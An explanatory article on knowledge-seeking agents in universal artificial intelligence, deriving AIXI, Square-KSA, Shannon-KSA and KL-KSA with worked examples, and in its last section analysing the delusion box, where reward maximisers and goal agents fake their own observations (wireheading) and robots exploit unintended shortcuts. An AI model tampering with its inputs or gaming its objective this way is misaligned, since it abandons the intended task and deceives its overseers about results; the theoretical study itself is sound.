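# Knowledge-seeking agents in universal AI and their resistance to self-delusion

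## What are AIXI and the family of agents built on it?

A knowledge-seeking agent is a theoretical artificial agent whose goal is to learn about the world it acts in. Most learning agents in the research literature instead pursue a reward, a number that comes from outside the agent and indicates how well it is doing. The idea of a knowledge-seeking agent belongs to universal artificial intelligence, the theory of how an agent with unlimited computing power should act in a world it does not know. Much of the interest in such agents comes from a claim about safety, that a reward maximiser would tamper with its own inputs if it had a hypothetical device called a delusion box, while a knowledge seeker would not.

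All of these agents descend from AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI maximises expected reward over every environment that a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones. It is incomputable, so nobody can run it, but it defines ideal behaviour against which to compare real systems. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) still describe it as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence, but acknowledge a wide gap between the theory and current practice.

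### The loop and the environment

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent and an environment that take turns. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action, such as the movement of a limb, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, together with a reward. The reward can be very sparse. A chess-playing agent might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 after all other moves.

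The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far, and the agent's next action may depend on any part of it. Practical reinforcement learning, the field that trains systems by reward, usually assumes that the latest observation contains all the relevant information about the past. Universal artificial intelligence drops that assumption. It also drops the assumption that the agent can undo its mistakes, so an environment may contain traps, which are situations the agent can never leave.

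In this theory, an environment is a computer program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. A program is consistent with a history if, given the actions in that history, it outputs exactly the observations and rewards that the agent received. Every program is consistent at the start, but as the history grows, most are ruled out because their output doesn't match it.

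### The universal prior and one update

Infinitely many programs are consistent with any finite history, and they give different predictions, so the agent needs a way to weight them. AIXI uses the universal prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s. A program $q$ of length $\ell(q)$ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces this rule to Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts and Ockham's preference for the simplest one.

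Some environments are noisy. One can treat noise as uncertainty over many deterministic programs, or let each environment in the model class (the set of environments the agent considers possible) assign probabilities to observations. John Aslanides takes the second route in a master's thesis on software versions of these agents, and it makes the arithmetic easier to see. In the notation of Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, an environment $\nu$ has weight $w_\nu$ and gives the next percept $e$ the probability $\nu(e)$. The agent's overall prediction is the mixture, written $\xi$:

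$$\xi(e) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(e)$$

After the agent sees $e$, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each environment $\nu$ by $\nu(e)/\xi(e)$. An environment gains weight if it gave $e$ a higher probability than the average, $\xi(e)$, and loses weight if it gave a lower one.

In a toy world, the agent presses a button and a lamp lights up green or red. The model class contains three environments, with unrealistically short programs to keep the numbers small.

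| Environment | Program length | Weight before | Probability of green | Weight after seeing green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always green | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Fair coin | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Always red | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

Before the first press, the mixture gives green a probability of 1/2 · 1 + 1/4 · 1/2 + 1/4 · 0 = 5/8. The lamp turns green. The weight of "always green" rises from 1/2 to 1/2 ÷ 5/8 = 4/5, the coin's weight falls from 1/4 to 1/5, and the weight of "always red" falls from 1/4 to 0, where it stays whatever happens later. The mixture now gives green a probability of 9/10 on the next press. The method relies on the strong assumption that the true environment is in the model class. AIXI's class contains all computable environments, so for AIXI the assumption is that the world is computable.

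### The choice rule

Prediction is half of the agent and planning is the other half. In cycle $k$, with a lifetime of $m$ cycles, AIXI picks its action by a rule that Hutter fits into one line. It is easier to follow in two, with $e_i$ standing for the observation and reward of cycle $i$ together:

$$W = \sum_{q\ \text{consistent}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

$$\text{action in cycle } k \;=\; \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big[\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big]\,W$$

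The first line defines $W$, the plausibility of one possible life of the agent, with actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ and percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$. $W$ is the total weight of all programs $q$ that, on a fixed universal computer, would turn those actions into those percepts. In the second line, the square bracket contains the reward the agent would collect in that life from now on. The rule works through the alternating max and sum signs backwards, from the end of life to the present, taking the best action at each future step and averaging over what the environment might return. The order matters because the agent will have seen the first lamp before it decides about the second, and its plan must account for that.

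The agent's horizon is the number of cycles over which it counts reward. The horizon can run to the end of a fixed lifetime, or it can move forward with the agent so that the agent always looks, say, ten cycles ahead. Many authors instead discount the future, multiplying rewards by a factor that shrinks the further away they are. An agent with a discount of 0.9 per cycle formally has an infinite horizon, but 95 per cent of the value it can gain or lose lies within the next 29 cycles. That distance is called the effective horizon.

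The lamp example shows how a longer horizon can lead an agent to explore. Suppose green gives a reward of 1 and red gives 0, and the agent can instead leave the button alone for a certain reward of 0.7. Looking one cycle ahead, it should leave the button alone, since pressing is worth only 0.625. Looking two cycles ahead, it should press. A green lamp would raise the value of the next press to 0.9, and after a red lamp the agent can fall back on 0.7, so pressing first is worth 0.625 + 5/8 · 0.9 + 3/8 · 0.7 = 1.45, compared with 1.4 for leaving the button alone twice. The agent explores because information improves its later choices, and only as far as it expects the information to increase its total reward, with no separate bonus for exploring.

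### From rewards to utilities

Nothing in the rule requires the bracketed quantity to be a reward. The reward is one entry in the history, and any other function of the history could take its place. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, use this freedom to define a whole family. An agent in the family consists of a utility function $u$, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to any history $h$; a horizon function $w$, which fixes how much utility at each future step counts; a prior over environments; and the sets of possible actions and observations. The values follow from two lines, in which $t$ is the cycle when planning starts and $|h|$ is the length of the history:

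$$v_t(ha) = \sum_{o}\xi(o\mid ha)\,v_t(hao)\qquad\qquad v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_{a} v_t(ha)$$

A utility agent assigns each action the average value, under its prior, of the histories the action may lead to. The value of a history is its own utility, $u$, plus the value of the best next action. AIXI is the utility agent whose $u$ returns the latest reward and whose prior is the universal one. If $u$ instead returns 1 when the agent has predicted its latest observation correctly, the agent seeks predictability. A knowledge seeker is a utility agent whose $u$ measures what it has learned.

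The mathematics of this generalisation stayed informal for a long time, until *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) made it rigorous. To guarantee that a best policy exists, the utility function has to be continuous, which means roughly that events in the very distant future cannot change the total by much. Otherwise, an agent might, for example, be able to collect a reward of $1 - 1/t$ once, at any time $t$. Collecting it eventually is better than never collecting it, but waiting one more step always increases it, so no policy is best. Because some programs stop producing output, Wyeth and Hutter also had to decide what utility to assign to a history that breaks off. The break can be treated as the agent's death or as ignorance about what follows, and the two readings can lead to different values.

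### Two measures from information theory

To turn "what it has learned" into a number, researchers borrow two quantities. The entropy of a probability distribution $p$ measures uncertainty in bits:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

In the lamp world, the starting weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 have an entropy of 1.5 bits. After one green lamp, the weights are 4/5 and 1/5, which have an entropy of about 0.72 bits. The agent's information gain is the drop in its uncertainty about which environment is real, about 0.78 bits.

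The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two distributions. It measures how badly $q$ does as a stand-in when $p$ is the truth:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

If the lamp is always green and the agent predicts with its starting mixture, the divergence is $\log_2(1 \div 5/8)$, or about 0.68 bits per press. Divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions agree. Swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value, so it is not a distance.

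### Why anyone proposed a knowledge seeker

One of Orseau's two complaints about AIXI was that it depends on a teacher. Someone has to decide what earns a reward, and that decision determines the agent's whole purpose. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) concluded that AIXI could not be considered fully autonomous and proposed the knowledge seeker, an agent that needs no teacher. He placed it halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff's method of prediction, which uses the same prior but observes without acting.

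The other complaint was that AIXI can settle into behaviour that is worse than the best available, which Orseau (2010) proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would, on average and in the long run, come to act as well as an agent that knew the true environment from the start. This property is a weak form of asymptotic optimality; the strong form requires the gap between the two agents' performance to vanish altogether, not just on average. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, explain that Orseau's proof relies mainly on the fact that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

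A small change to the lamp world shows how an agent can get stuck. Suppose the reward for playing safe rises from 0.7 to 0.75 and the agent looks two cycles ahead at every step. Pressing first is now worth about 1.47 and playing safe is worth 1.5, so the agent plays safe. Because playing safe reveals nothing about the lamp, the agent's beliefs and calculations stay the same and it plays safe forever, even if the lamp would have been green every time. A horizon of three cycles would fix this case, but Orseau showed that lengthening the horizon does not solve the problem in general. His result covers agents with infinite horizons and any prior that the agent fixes at the start and changes only by updating.

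The proof uses an environment that punishes some action until the agent has tried it for the last time, and then makes that action the best one. The agent never discovers the change because it never tries the action again. The last try happens at a particular cycle, so an ordinary program can make the switch then, and AIXI's hypotheses included that program from the start. In Aslanides's version of the theorem, there is an environment in which AIXI's value, on a scale from 0 to 1, stays exactly 1/2 below the best achievable value from some cycle onwards.

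This is less damaging if AIXI is judged by its definition, which is to earn the highest expected reward averaged over all environments with the universal prior. It still does that, because the theorem concerns single environments. The demand is also severe. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no agent with computable discounting can satisfy the strong form in all deterministic computable environments, and that no agent can satisfy the weak form under some kinds of discounting. AIXI's dependence on its prior is a more serious weakness. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an unlucky choice of prior can make AIXI misbehave drastically, and the agent may never recover. A system that only predicts will see enough data to correct a bad prior, but an agent's actions determine what data it sees, so a bad prior can lead it to avoid the observations that would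 correct it.

Giving up reward, as Orseau did, is one of several responses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points to a milder one, which keeps the reward and adds exploration through Thompson sampling. The agent draws one environment at random from its beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real. Leike proved that such an agent's value converges to the best achievable value. In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau said that the usual conflict between exploring and exploiting disappears for a knowledge seeker, because "exploration is exploitation". He also admitted that his first knowledge-seeking agent worked only in deterministic environments (Muehlhauser 2013, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*).

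That first version dates from 2011, when Ring and Orseau also considered how it would behave with access to the delusion box. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) extended the idea to noisy worlds with a new utility based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Orseau's *Universal knowledge-seeking agents* (2014), published in *Theoretical Computer Science*, gives the full account of the original agent.

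## How can seeking knowledge be written as a utility function?

Ring and Orseau measured learning by elimination: an agent that has learned more has fewer deterministic programs left that fit its history. They write $\rho(h)$ for the total prior weight of the programs that remain after the history $h$. Their knowledge seeker has this utility function and this horizon function:

$$u(h) = -\rho(h)\qquad\qquad w(t,k) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } k - t = m\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

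The utility rises as the surviving weight falls. Adding 1 to the utility changes no decision and gives $1-\rho(h)$, which is the weight the agent has ruled out if the prior weights sum to 1. The agent therefore tries to rule out as much prior weight as possible. Adding 1 also moves the utility from the range −1 to 0 into the range 0 to 1, which Ring and Orseau require of every utility function in their family.

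The horizon function counts utility only at a single moment, $m$ cycles ahead. Since $\rho(h)$ is a running total, its value at that moment already reflects everything the agent has ruled out by then. Adding it up in every cycle would count early discoveries repeatedly and favour small, quick discoveries over large, slow ones. An agent that values only the total at that later moment will spend several cycles fetching a key that gives it no new knowledge if the key opens a room where it can learn something.

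Suppose that 100 equally likely programs remain, and the agent can run one of two experiments. In the even experiment, 50 programs predict a green lamp and 50 a red one. In the lopsided experiment, 75 programs predict green and the other 25 each predict a different colour. The even experiment always leaves 50 programs. The lopsided one leaves 75 with probability 3/4 and only one with probability 1/4, an average of 56.5. Ring and Orseau's agent chooses the even experiment because it expects fewer programs to survive. The probability $p$ of each outcome is also the share of the programs' total weight that survives it, so the expected surviving share is $\sum p^2$.

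### Two ways to reward surprise

That sum of squares gave its name to Square-KSA, one of two agents that Orseau derived from the same idea. The other, Shannon-KSA, takes a logarithm. Aslanides defines both by the probability that the mixture $\xi$ gave to the latest percept $e_t$, given the history $h$ before it:

$$u_{\text{Square}} = -\xi(e_t\mid h)\qquad\qquad u_{\text{Shannon}} = -\log_2 \xi(e_t\mid h)$$

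Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA are both entropy seekers, meaning they value percepts they did not expect. They rank single percepts identically, with less probable ones higher, and disagree only when they average over possible outcomes. Square-KSA's expected utility is $-\sum\xi^2$, and Shannon-KSA's is the entropy of the mixture's prediction, $\mathrm{Ent}(\xi)$. In the example with 100 programs, the even experiment has an entropy of 1 bit and the lopsided one has about 1.97 bits, so Shannon-KSA picks the lopsided experiment, which Square-KSA rejects. Shannon-KSA puts more value on that experiment's one-in-four chance of identifying the true program outright.

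The logarithm also makes utilities add up properly. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its percepts, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. For example, one plan might lead to two percepts of probability 1/2 each, and another to a percept of probability 1/4 followed by one that was certain. Both plans leave a quarter of the weight, so the agent ends up knowing equally much. Shannon-KSA gives both plans 2 bits, but Square-KSA gives the first −1 and the second −1.25 when its utility is added up cycle by cycle. Ring and Orseau's version avoids this by scoring the whole history once, at the end. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), a survey of AIXI's variants, also states both utilities in terms of the whole history.

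Square-KSA's utility stays between −1 and 0 in each cycle, but Shannon-KSA's has no upper limit. A percept of probability 1/1,024 has a utility of 10 bits, and one of probability $2^{-1000}$ has a utility of 1,000 bits. Strictly speaking, Shannon-KSA therefore doesn't meet Aslanides's definition of a utility agent, which requires a bounded utility function. This matters little in practice because the agent plans using expected utility. A percept of probability $p$ contributes $p\log_2(1/p)$ to the expected utility, and this contribution shrinks towards zero as $p$ does. With $N$ possible percepts, the expected utility of a cycle cannot exceed $\log_2 N$ bits.

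Programs that stop producing output cause a less obvious difficulty. The universal prior gives them some weight, so its probabilities for the next percept can sum to less than 1. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how this misleads Shannon-KSA, using an example with two equally likely environments and two actions. The first action produces a percept only 10 per cent of the time, but that percept is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other. The second action produces a percept half of the time, and it is 0 in both. Only the first action can tell the environments apart, but the uncorrected entropy formula gives it $2 \cdot 0.05 \cdot \log_2 20 \approx 0.43$ bits and the second action 0.5 bits. Leike and Hutter therefore rescale the probabilities to sum to 1, which makes the first action worth 1 bit and the second worth 0.

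### Rewarding a change in belief

The information seeker, KL-KSA, does not score the percept at all. It scores what the percept does to the agent's beliefs. Write $w(\nu)$ for the weight of environment $\nu$ before the percept $e$ arrives and $w(\nu\mid e)$ for its weight afterwards. The utility is the information gain:

$$u_{\text{KL}} = \mathrm{Ent}\big(w(\cdot)\big) - \mathrm{Ent}\big(w(\cdot\mid e)\big)$$

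The formula contains no divergence, and the name makes sense only once the agent plans ahead and averages the gain over the percepts it might receive. Aslanides carries out the calculation, following Tor Lattimore's doctoral thesis. It starts by writing out the two entropies:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{IG}] = \sum_e \xi(e)\sum_\nu\Big[w(\nu\mid e)\log_2 w(\nu\mid e) - w(\nu)\log_2 w(\nu)\Big]$$

By Bayes' rule, $\xi(e)\,w(\nu\mid e)$ equals $w(\nu)\,\nu(e)$, which deals with the first term in the bracket. The second term does not depend on $e$. It therefore makes no difference whether one averages it with the probabilities $\xi(e)$ or $\nu(e)$, because both sum to 1. Putting $\nu(e)$ into both terms gives:

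$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{IG}] = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\sum_e \nu(e)\,\log_2\frac{w(\nu\mid e)}{w(\nu)}$$

The fraction is the factor of the Bayesian update, $\nu(e)/\xi(e)$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{IG}] = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\sum_e \nu(e)\,\log_2\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)} = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)$$

The expected information gain is the average divergence of each environment from the mixture, weighted by how strongly the agent believes in that environment. An action has value for KL-KSA exactly when the environments the agent still considers possible give different probabilities for what will follow. If they all give the same probabilities, the action has no value, even when its outcome is unpredictable.

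### Why the gains add up, and why one can be negative

Over a series of percepts, each intermediate entropy appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, and everything cancels except the two ends:

$$(\mathrm{Ent}_0 - \mathrm{Ent}_1) + (\mathrm{Ent}_1 - \mathrm{Ent}_2) + \dots + (\mathrm{Ent}_{m-1} - \mathrm{Ent}_m) = \mathrm{Ent}_0 - \mathrm{Ent}_m$$

Entropy is never negative, so the agent's total information gain cannot exceed the uncertainty it started with. The utility available to an information seeker is therefore limited, and the more it learns, the less remains to be gained. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) uses the same limit to control a different agent, which explores by letting a human mentor take over. The probability that the mentor takes over is at most proportional to the expected information gain, and these gains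 have a finite sum, so the takeovers become rare.

The agent may never use up the whole budget, because some environments differ only in ways that no observation has yet revealed. Aslanides's example is the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. Its predictions through Tuesday match those of the ordinary hypothesis that emeralds stay green, so no experiment before Wednesday can separate the two, and some uncertainty remains. If emeralds are still green on Wednesday, the agent can rule out this version, but not one with a later date.

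A single percept can also raise the entropy. Suppose a closed room contains either a garden or a brick wall, and the agent considers both equally likely, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. Looking through a frosted pane in the door gives the right impression 90 per cent of the time. If the first look suggests a garden, the agent's belief in the garden rises to 0.9 and its entropy falls to 0.47 bits, so the look is worth 0.53 bits. If the second look suggests a wall, the belief returns to 0.5 and the entropy to 1 bit, so that look is worth −0.53 bits. The two gains sum to zero because the agent has returned to its original beliefs.

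The loss can be very large when there are many environments. An agent might give weight 0.999 to one simple environment and spread the remaining 0.001 evenly over $2^{1000}$ complicated ones. Its entropy is then about 1 bit, but if an observation refutes the simple environment, the entropy jumps to 1,000 bits and the utility of that cycle is about −999. For a class of $N$ environments, the utility of one cycle lies between $-\log_2 N$ and $\log_2 N$, but there is no such limit for an infinite class. The amount the agent can still expect to learn may jump as well. Leike points out that a knowledge seeker's value can change by any amount in one step, while a reward seeker's value changes by at most 1 on the usual scale.

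Penalising an agent for discovering that it was wrong seems odd, and some researchers avoid this by measuring the divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones, $\mathrm{KL}\big(w(\cdot\mid e)\,\|\,w(\cdot)\big)$. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), which traces the idea of knowledge seeking back to work by Storck and others in 1995, defines KL-KSA this way. On this measure, the first look through the frosted pane is worth 0.53 bits and the second 0.74, although the agent ends up exactly as uncertain as it started. Gureckis Lab's *A Note About Negative Information* (2021) attributes much of the confusion over negative gains to inconsistent terminology across fields. In physics, Yu and Goyal's *Principle of Information Increase* (2023) calls a similar pair of measures differential and relative information gain, and finds that they have very different characteristics.

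The choice of measure doesn't affect KL-KSA's behaviour, because the agent chooses actions by the measure's average over the percepts it considers possible. For both measures, that average is $\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)$. It is never negative, so the agent never expects an observation to lower its utility, even if some do. The choice matters more for systems that receive the measure as a reward after each observation. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) does this with learned world models, computing a divergence between the model's estimates of the current state with and without the latest observation.

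### The door and the screen

The example of the room with the garden or the wall shows how surprise differs from learning. Suppose that, besides looking through the frosted pane, the agent can open the door, which settles for certain whether there is a garden or a wall. It can also watch a screen that shows one of 256 symbols at random in every cycle, with the same probabilities whatever the room contains, or it can stare at a blank wall. The table gives the expected utility of each action in the first cycle.

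| Action | Square-KSA | Shannon-KSA | KL-KSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stare at the blank wall | −1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Open the door | −1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Look through the frosted pane | −1/2 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Watch the screen | −1/256 | 8 bits | 0 bits |

When the agent opens the door, it is equally likely to see a garden or a wall, so either observation has a surprise of 1 bit. Its uncertainty falls from 1 bit to zero, so it also learns 1 bit. At the frosted pane, the two impressions are equally likely, so the surprise is still 1 bit, but the agent learns only about half a bit because the impression may be wrong. The screen has an entropy of $\log_2 256 = 8$ bits, but the agent learns nothing about the room from it. Both hypotheses assign each symbol a probability of 1/256, so the mixture does too, and every divergence is zero.

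Splitting the logarithm in the divergence, $\log_2(\nu/\xi) = \log_2\nu - \log_2\xi$, and rearranging gives the general relation between the columns for Shannon-KSA and KL-KSA:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(\xi) = \underbrace{\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)}_{\text{expected information gain}} + \underbrace{\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{Ent}(\nu)}_{\text{expected noise}}$$

Expected surprise is the sum of what the agent expects to learn and the noise it expects to see. For the frosted pane, the 1 bit of surprise consists of 0.53 bits of information and 0.47 bits of noise. For the screen, all 8 bits are noise. A deterministic environment gives every percept a probability of 0 or 1, so the entropy of its percepts is zero. If every environment in the model class is deterministic, the noise term is zero and expected surprise equals expected learning. Leike notes that the entropy seeker and the information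 seeker then have the same value function.

Ring and Orseau's original utility fails for a related reason. In a deterministic class, $\rho(h)$ can fall only if an observation rules out some program. If environments may be random, the corresponding quantity is the probability that the mixture gives to the history. This can fall without any environment losing weight, so it no longer measures how much the agent has ruled out. Each look at the screen divides it by 256, whereas opening the door divides it by 2.

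### How noise captures an entropy seeker

An entropy seeker that prefers the screen will not open the door later. Suppose that Shannon-KSA has ten cycles to live. If it watches the screen throughout, it expects 80 bits. If it spends one cycle opening the door and the other nine watching the screen, it expects 73. Opening the door yields 1 bit, but the agent gives up the 8 bits it would have expected from the screen in that cycle. This is true whether it lives for ten cycles or ten million, so it never finds out what is in the room. Square-KSA makes the same choice, since its value for the screen, −1/256, is greater than its value for the door, −1/2, in every cycle.

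Aslanides describes this as a general way to trap entropy seekers. If a noise generator has enough different symbols, the improbability of each symbol outweighs anything the agent could learn elsewhere. In this example, three equally likely symbols would be enough, because $\log_2 3$ is about 1.58 bits and the door yields only 1. A weaker source of noise traps the agent once it has learned everything else. When Shannon-KSA already knows what is in the room, each look through the frosted pane is still worth 0.47 bits to it, and staring at the wall is worth nothing. Aslanides's software versions of these agents behave the same way, and deep learning researchers later encountered the problem again, calling it the noisy television.

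In the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau acknowledged that his 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever, and said that one could well consider this a kind of self-delusion. It is milder than using a delusion box, because the agent leaves its inputs and beliefs intact and only chooses what to look at. But the outcome is similar, because the utility was meant to measure learning and the agent can collect unlimited utility without learning anything.

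The screen also undermines Orseau's reason for trusting a knowledge seeker. He argued that an agent cannot fake knowledge because it already knows whatever it would put into the environment. That is true of a message the agent has written, but an agent that builds a random number generator does not know what numbers the generator will produce, and an entropy seeker would value every one. An entropy seeker can therefore manufacture its own utility in a world that contains real randomness, so Orseau's argument holds for it only if the world is deterministic.

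### How the 2013 agent removes the fault

KL-KSA's expected utility is Shannon-KSA's minus the noise. Orseau and colleagues defined it for any countable class of stochastic environments (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) and showed that it does not treat noise as information. In the example of the door and the screen, KL-KSA opens the door at once. It then has nothing left to learn, so it is indifferent between the screen and the blank wall.

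The subtraction also limits how long an imperfect source can hold the agent's attention. From the starting position, the first look through the frosted pane is worth 0.53 bits. The second is worth 0.21 bits on average and the third 0.12, because each look mostly confirms what the agent already believes. The agent moves on as soon as another part of the world offers more than the next look. For Shannon-KSA, the value of a look never falls below the 0.47 bits of noise. Orseau expected the new agent to move between sources in this way and sometimes return to earlier ones, and called it "not a monomaniac agent".

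He also thought, more tentatively, that the new agent would behave better than the old one even in deterministic environments. The two agents are identical when the model class is deterministic, so any improvement must come from the wider model class rather than the new formula alone. Unlike an agent that considers only deterministic programs, one that also considers random environments can conclude that a very complicated source is, for its purposes, random, and lose interest in it.

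To resist noise, the agent needs both the new utility and a model class that includes the hypothesis "this screen is random". Suppose it instead treats noise as uncertainty over deterministic programs, with one program for every sequence of symbols that the screen might show. Each look then rules out 255 out of every 256 of those programs, which the agent counts as learning 8 bits about which program is real. KL-KSA therefore values watching the screen as much as Shannon-KSA does.

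Even then, the agent has to find out that the screen is random. If it gives equal weight to a random screen and to one that always shows the same known symbol, the first look has an expected gain of about 0.98 bits, nearly as much as opening the door. After that look, almost nothing is left to learn from the screen and the agent can leave. More elaborate hypotheses about hidden patterns would keep it watching for longer, but if the prior has finite entropy, the expected gains from the screen still have a finite sum. They must therefore eventually fall below those from any source that offers a fixed amount of information each time.

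However, a prior over infinitely many environments can have infinite entropy, as the universal prior does, and the difference between the first and last entropy is then undefined. The sum of divergences is still finite if the agent plans a finite number of cycles ahead, because by the relation above it cannot exceed the entropy of the percepts, which is at most $\log_2 N$ bits per cycle with $N$ possible percepts. This is why the formal definition of the information seeker uses divergences instead of entropy drops. Leike notes that an agent with an infinite horizon needs either discounting or a prior with finite entropy.

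Aslanides compares Shannon-KSA to Jürgen Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity, in which an agent gets utility from progress in compressing its observations. KL-KSA seems the closer match, since random symbols have high entropy but allow no progress in compression. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) adopts Schmidhuber's view and counts a pattern as valuable only if it is neither random nor trivial and the agent can currently get better at compressing or predicting it. Curiosity therefore depends on the agent's abilities. KL-KSA has unlimited computing power, so the corresponding limits are its model class and prior, which the designer still chooses even though no teacher gives rewards.

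## Why does a reward maximiser fake its inputs when a knowledge seeker does not?

An entropy seeker in front of a noisy screen wastes its time, but it still sees the world as it is. Ring and Orseau asked what agents would do if they could choose what they saw. They expected any intelligent agent in the real world to gain much control over its immediate surroundings, including the equipment that delivers its observations, and to find shortcuts its designers never intended. Even a simple robot, rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles in the hope that it will explore, soon discovers that turning in circles earns the most reward. The delusion box is an extreme version of such a shortcut.

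### How the delusion box works

Ring and Orseau divide the world into two parts. The inner environment produces the true observation, $o^e$. The delusion box sits between the inner environment and the agent, and turns the true observation into the one that the agent receives, $o$. The agent's action in cycle $t$ also has two parts:

$$a_t = \langle d_t,\; a^e_t\rangle\qquad\qquad o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

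The part $a^e_t$ is an ordinary action, such as pressing a button, and goes to the inner environment. The part $d_t$ is a program that the box runs on the true observation. At the start, the box runs a program that changes nothing. The agent can then send a different program in every cycle, such as "whatever arrives, show a green lamp".

The inner environment has no access to the program, so it cannot respond differently when the agent uses the box. The agent is also immortal and risks nothing by ignoring the world. It does not know at first that its actions have two parts, and has to discover the box like any other feature of its surroundings. Ring and Orseau assume it has already explored enough to assign the existence of a box whatever probability $P$ their argument requires.

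The box and the inner environment together form one ordinary environment, so the equations for utility agents apply unchanged. The agent's history contains both the faked observations and the programs that the agent sent, so the agent can know that an observation is fake. Whether it chooses to fake observations depends on whether its utility function distinguishes them from real ones.

Faking a reward in this way is often called wireheading, after experiments in which rats neglected eating so that they could activate a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a simpler version of the box that acts only on the reward. In this notation, if an agent has altered its reward sensor to always report 1, its delusion function returns 1 for every true reward.

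### Why rewards, goals and predictions fail

Ring and Orseau present their results as numbered statements with supporting arguments. According to Statement 1, the reward maximiser will use the box. Write $\bar r$ for the average reward per cycle that the agent expects if it leaves the box alone. On a scale where the maximum reward in every cycle is worth 1, the two options have these values:

$$v(\text{use}) > P\cdot 1\qquad\qquad v(\text{do not use}) < P\,\bar r + (1-P)\cdot 1$$

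If the box exists, using it gives a reward of 1 in every cycle. If it doesn't exist, the first bound counts the attempt as worth nothing. The second bound assumes that an honest agent earns $\bar r$ if there is a box and the maximum reward if there is none. Both bounds are deliberately unfavourable to the box, but it still wins as soon as

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If an agent expects an honest reward of 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. At $P = 0.7$, using the box is worth more than 0.70 and leaving it alone less than 0.65. An agent that expects an honest reward of 0.9 may need to be about 91 per cent sure. These thresholds are upper limits, because an agent would rarely lose its entire reward by sending a program to a box that doesn't exist.

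The argument works for any prior, not just AIXI's. Ring and Orseau add that a Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial, would not prevent the agent from using the box. This makes sense because using the box increases the utility that such a machine would be designed to maximise.

Hibbard (2011) observed in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the arguments for the first three statements "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". One gap is the assumption that the agent has explored enough. AIXI can stop exploring, so it might settle into a safe routine and never find the box. Statement 1 therefore applies to a reward maximiser that has found the box and is confident that it works.

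Hutter thought in 2012 that AIXI would probably not take drugs, by which he meant hacking its reward system, because it would die and collect little long-term reward. Ring and Orseau, whose paper he pointed readers to, compare the delusion box to a drug, but point out that an agent using the box can still reason and receive information. It can rewrite the reward and leave the rest of the observation intact, so it can still watch for danger. Hutter's argument is therefore much weaker for a delusion box.

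Statement 2 concerns an agent with a goal it can reach only once. Its utility is 1 when its observations satisfy the goal and 0 otherwise, and each cycle of delay halves the value of success. Suppose the designers want it to repair a lamp, and define success as seeing the lamp light up green three times in a row. Reaching this goal by repairing the lamp takes ten cycles, so it is worth at most $2^{-10}$, or 1/1,024. With the box, three fake observations are enough, which is worth at least $P\cdot 2^{-3}$, or $P/8$. The agent uses the box if $P$ is above 1/128, which is less than 1 per cent.

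In general, if $|o^+|$ is the length of the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal and $l$ is the length of the honest route, the threshold is $2^{|o^+|-l}$. If the shortcut saves one cycle, the threshold probability is one half, and each further cycle saved halves it. If the honest route is as short as the fake one, the threshold is 1 and the agent has no reason to cheat under this argument. The agent is easily tempted because it is impatient and because its goal refers only to observations, so seeing three green lamps counts as success whether or not it has repaired anything.

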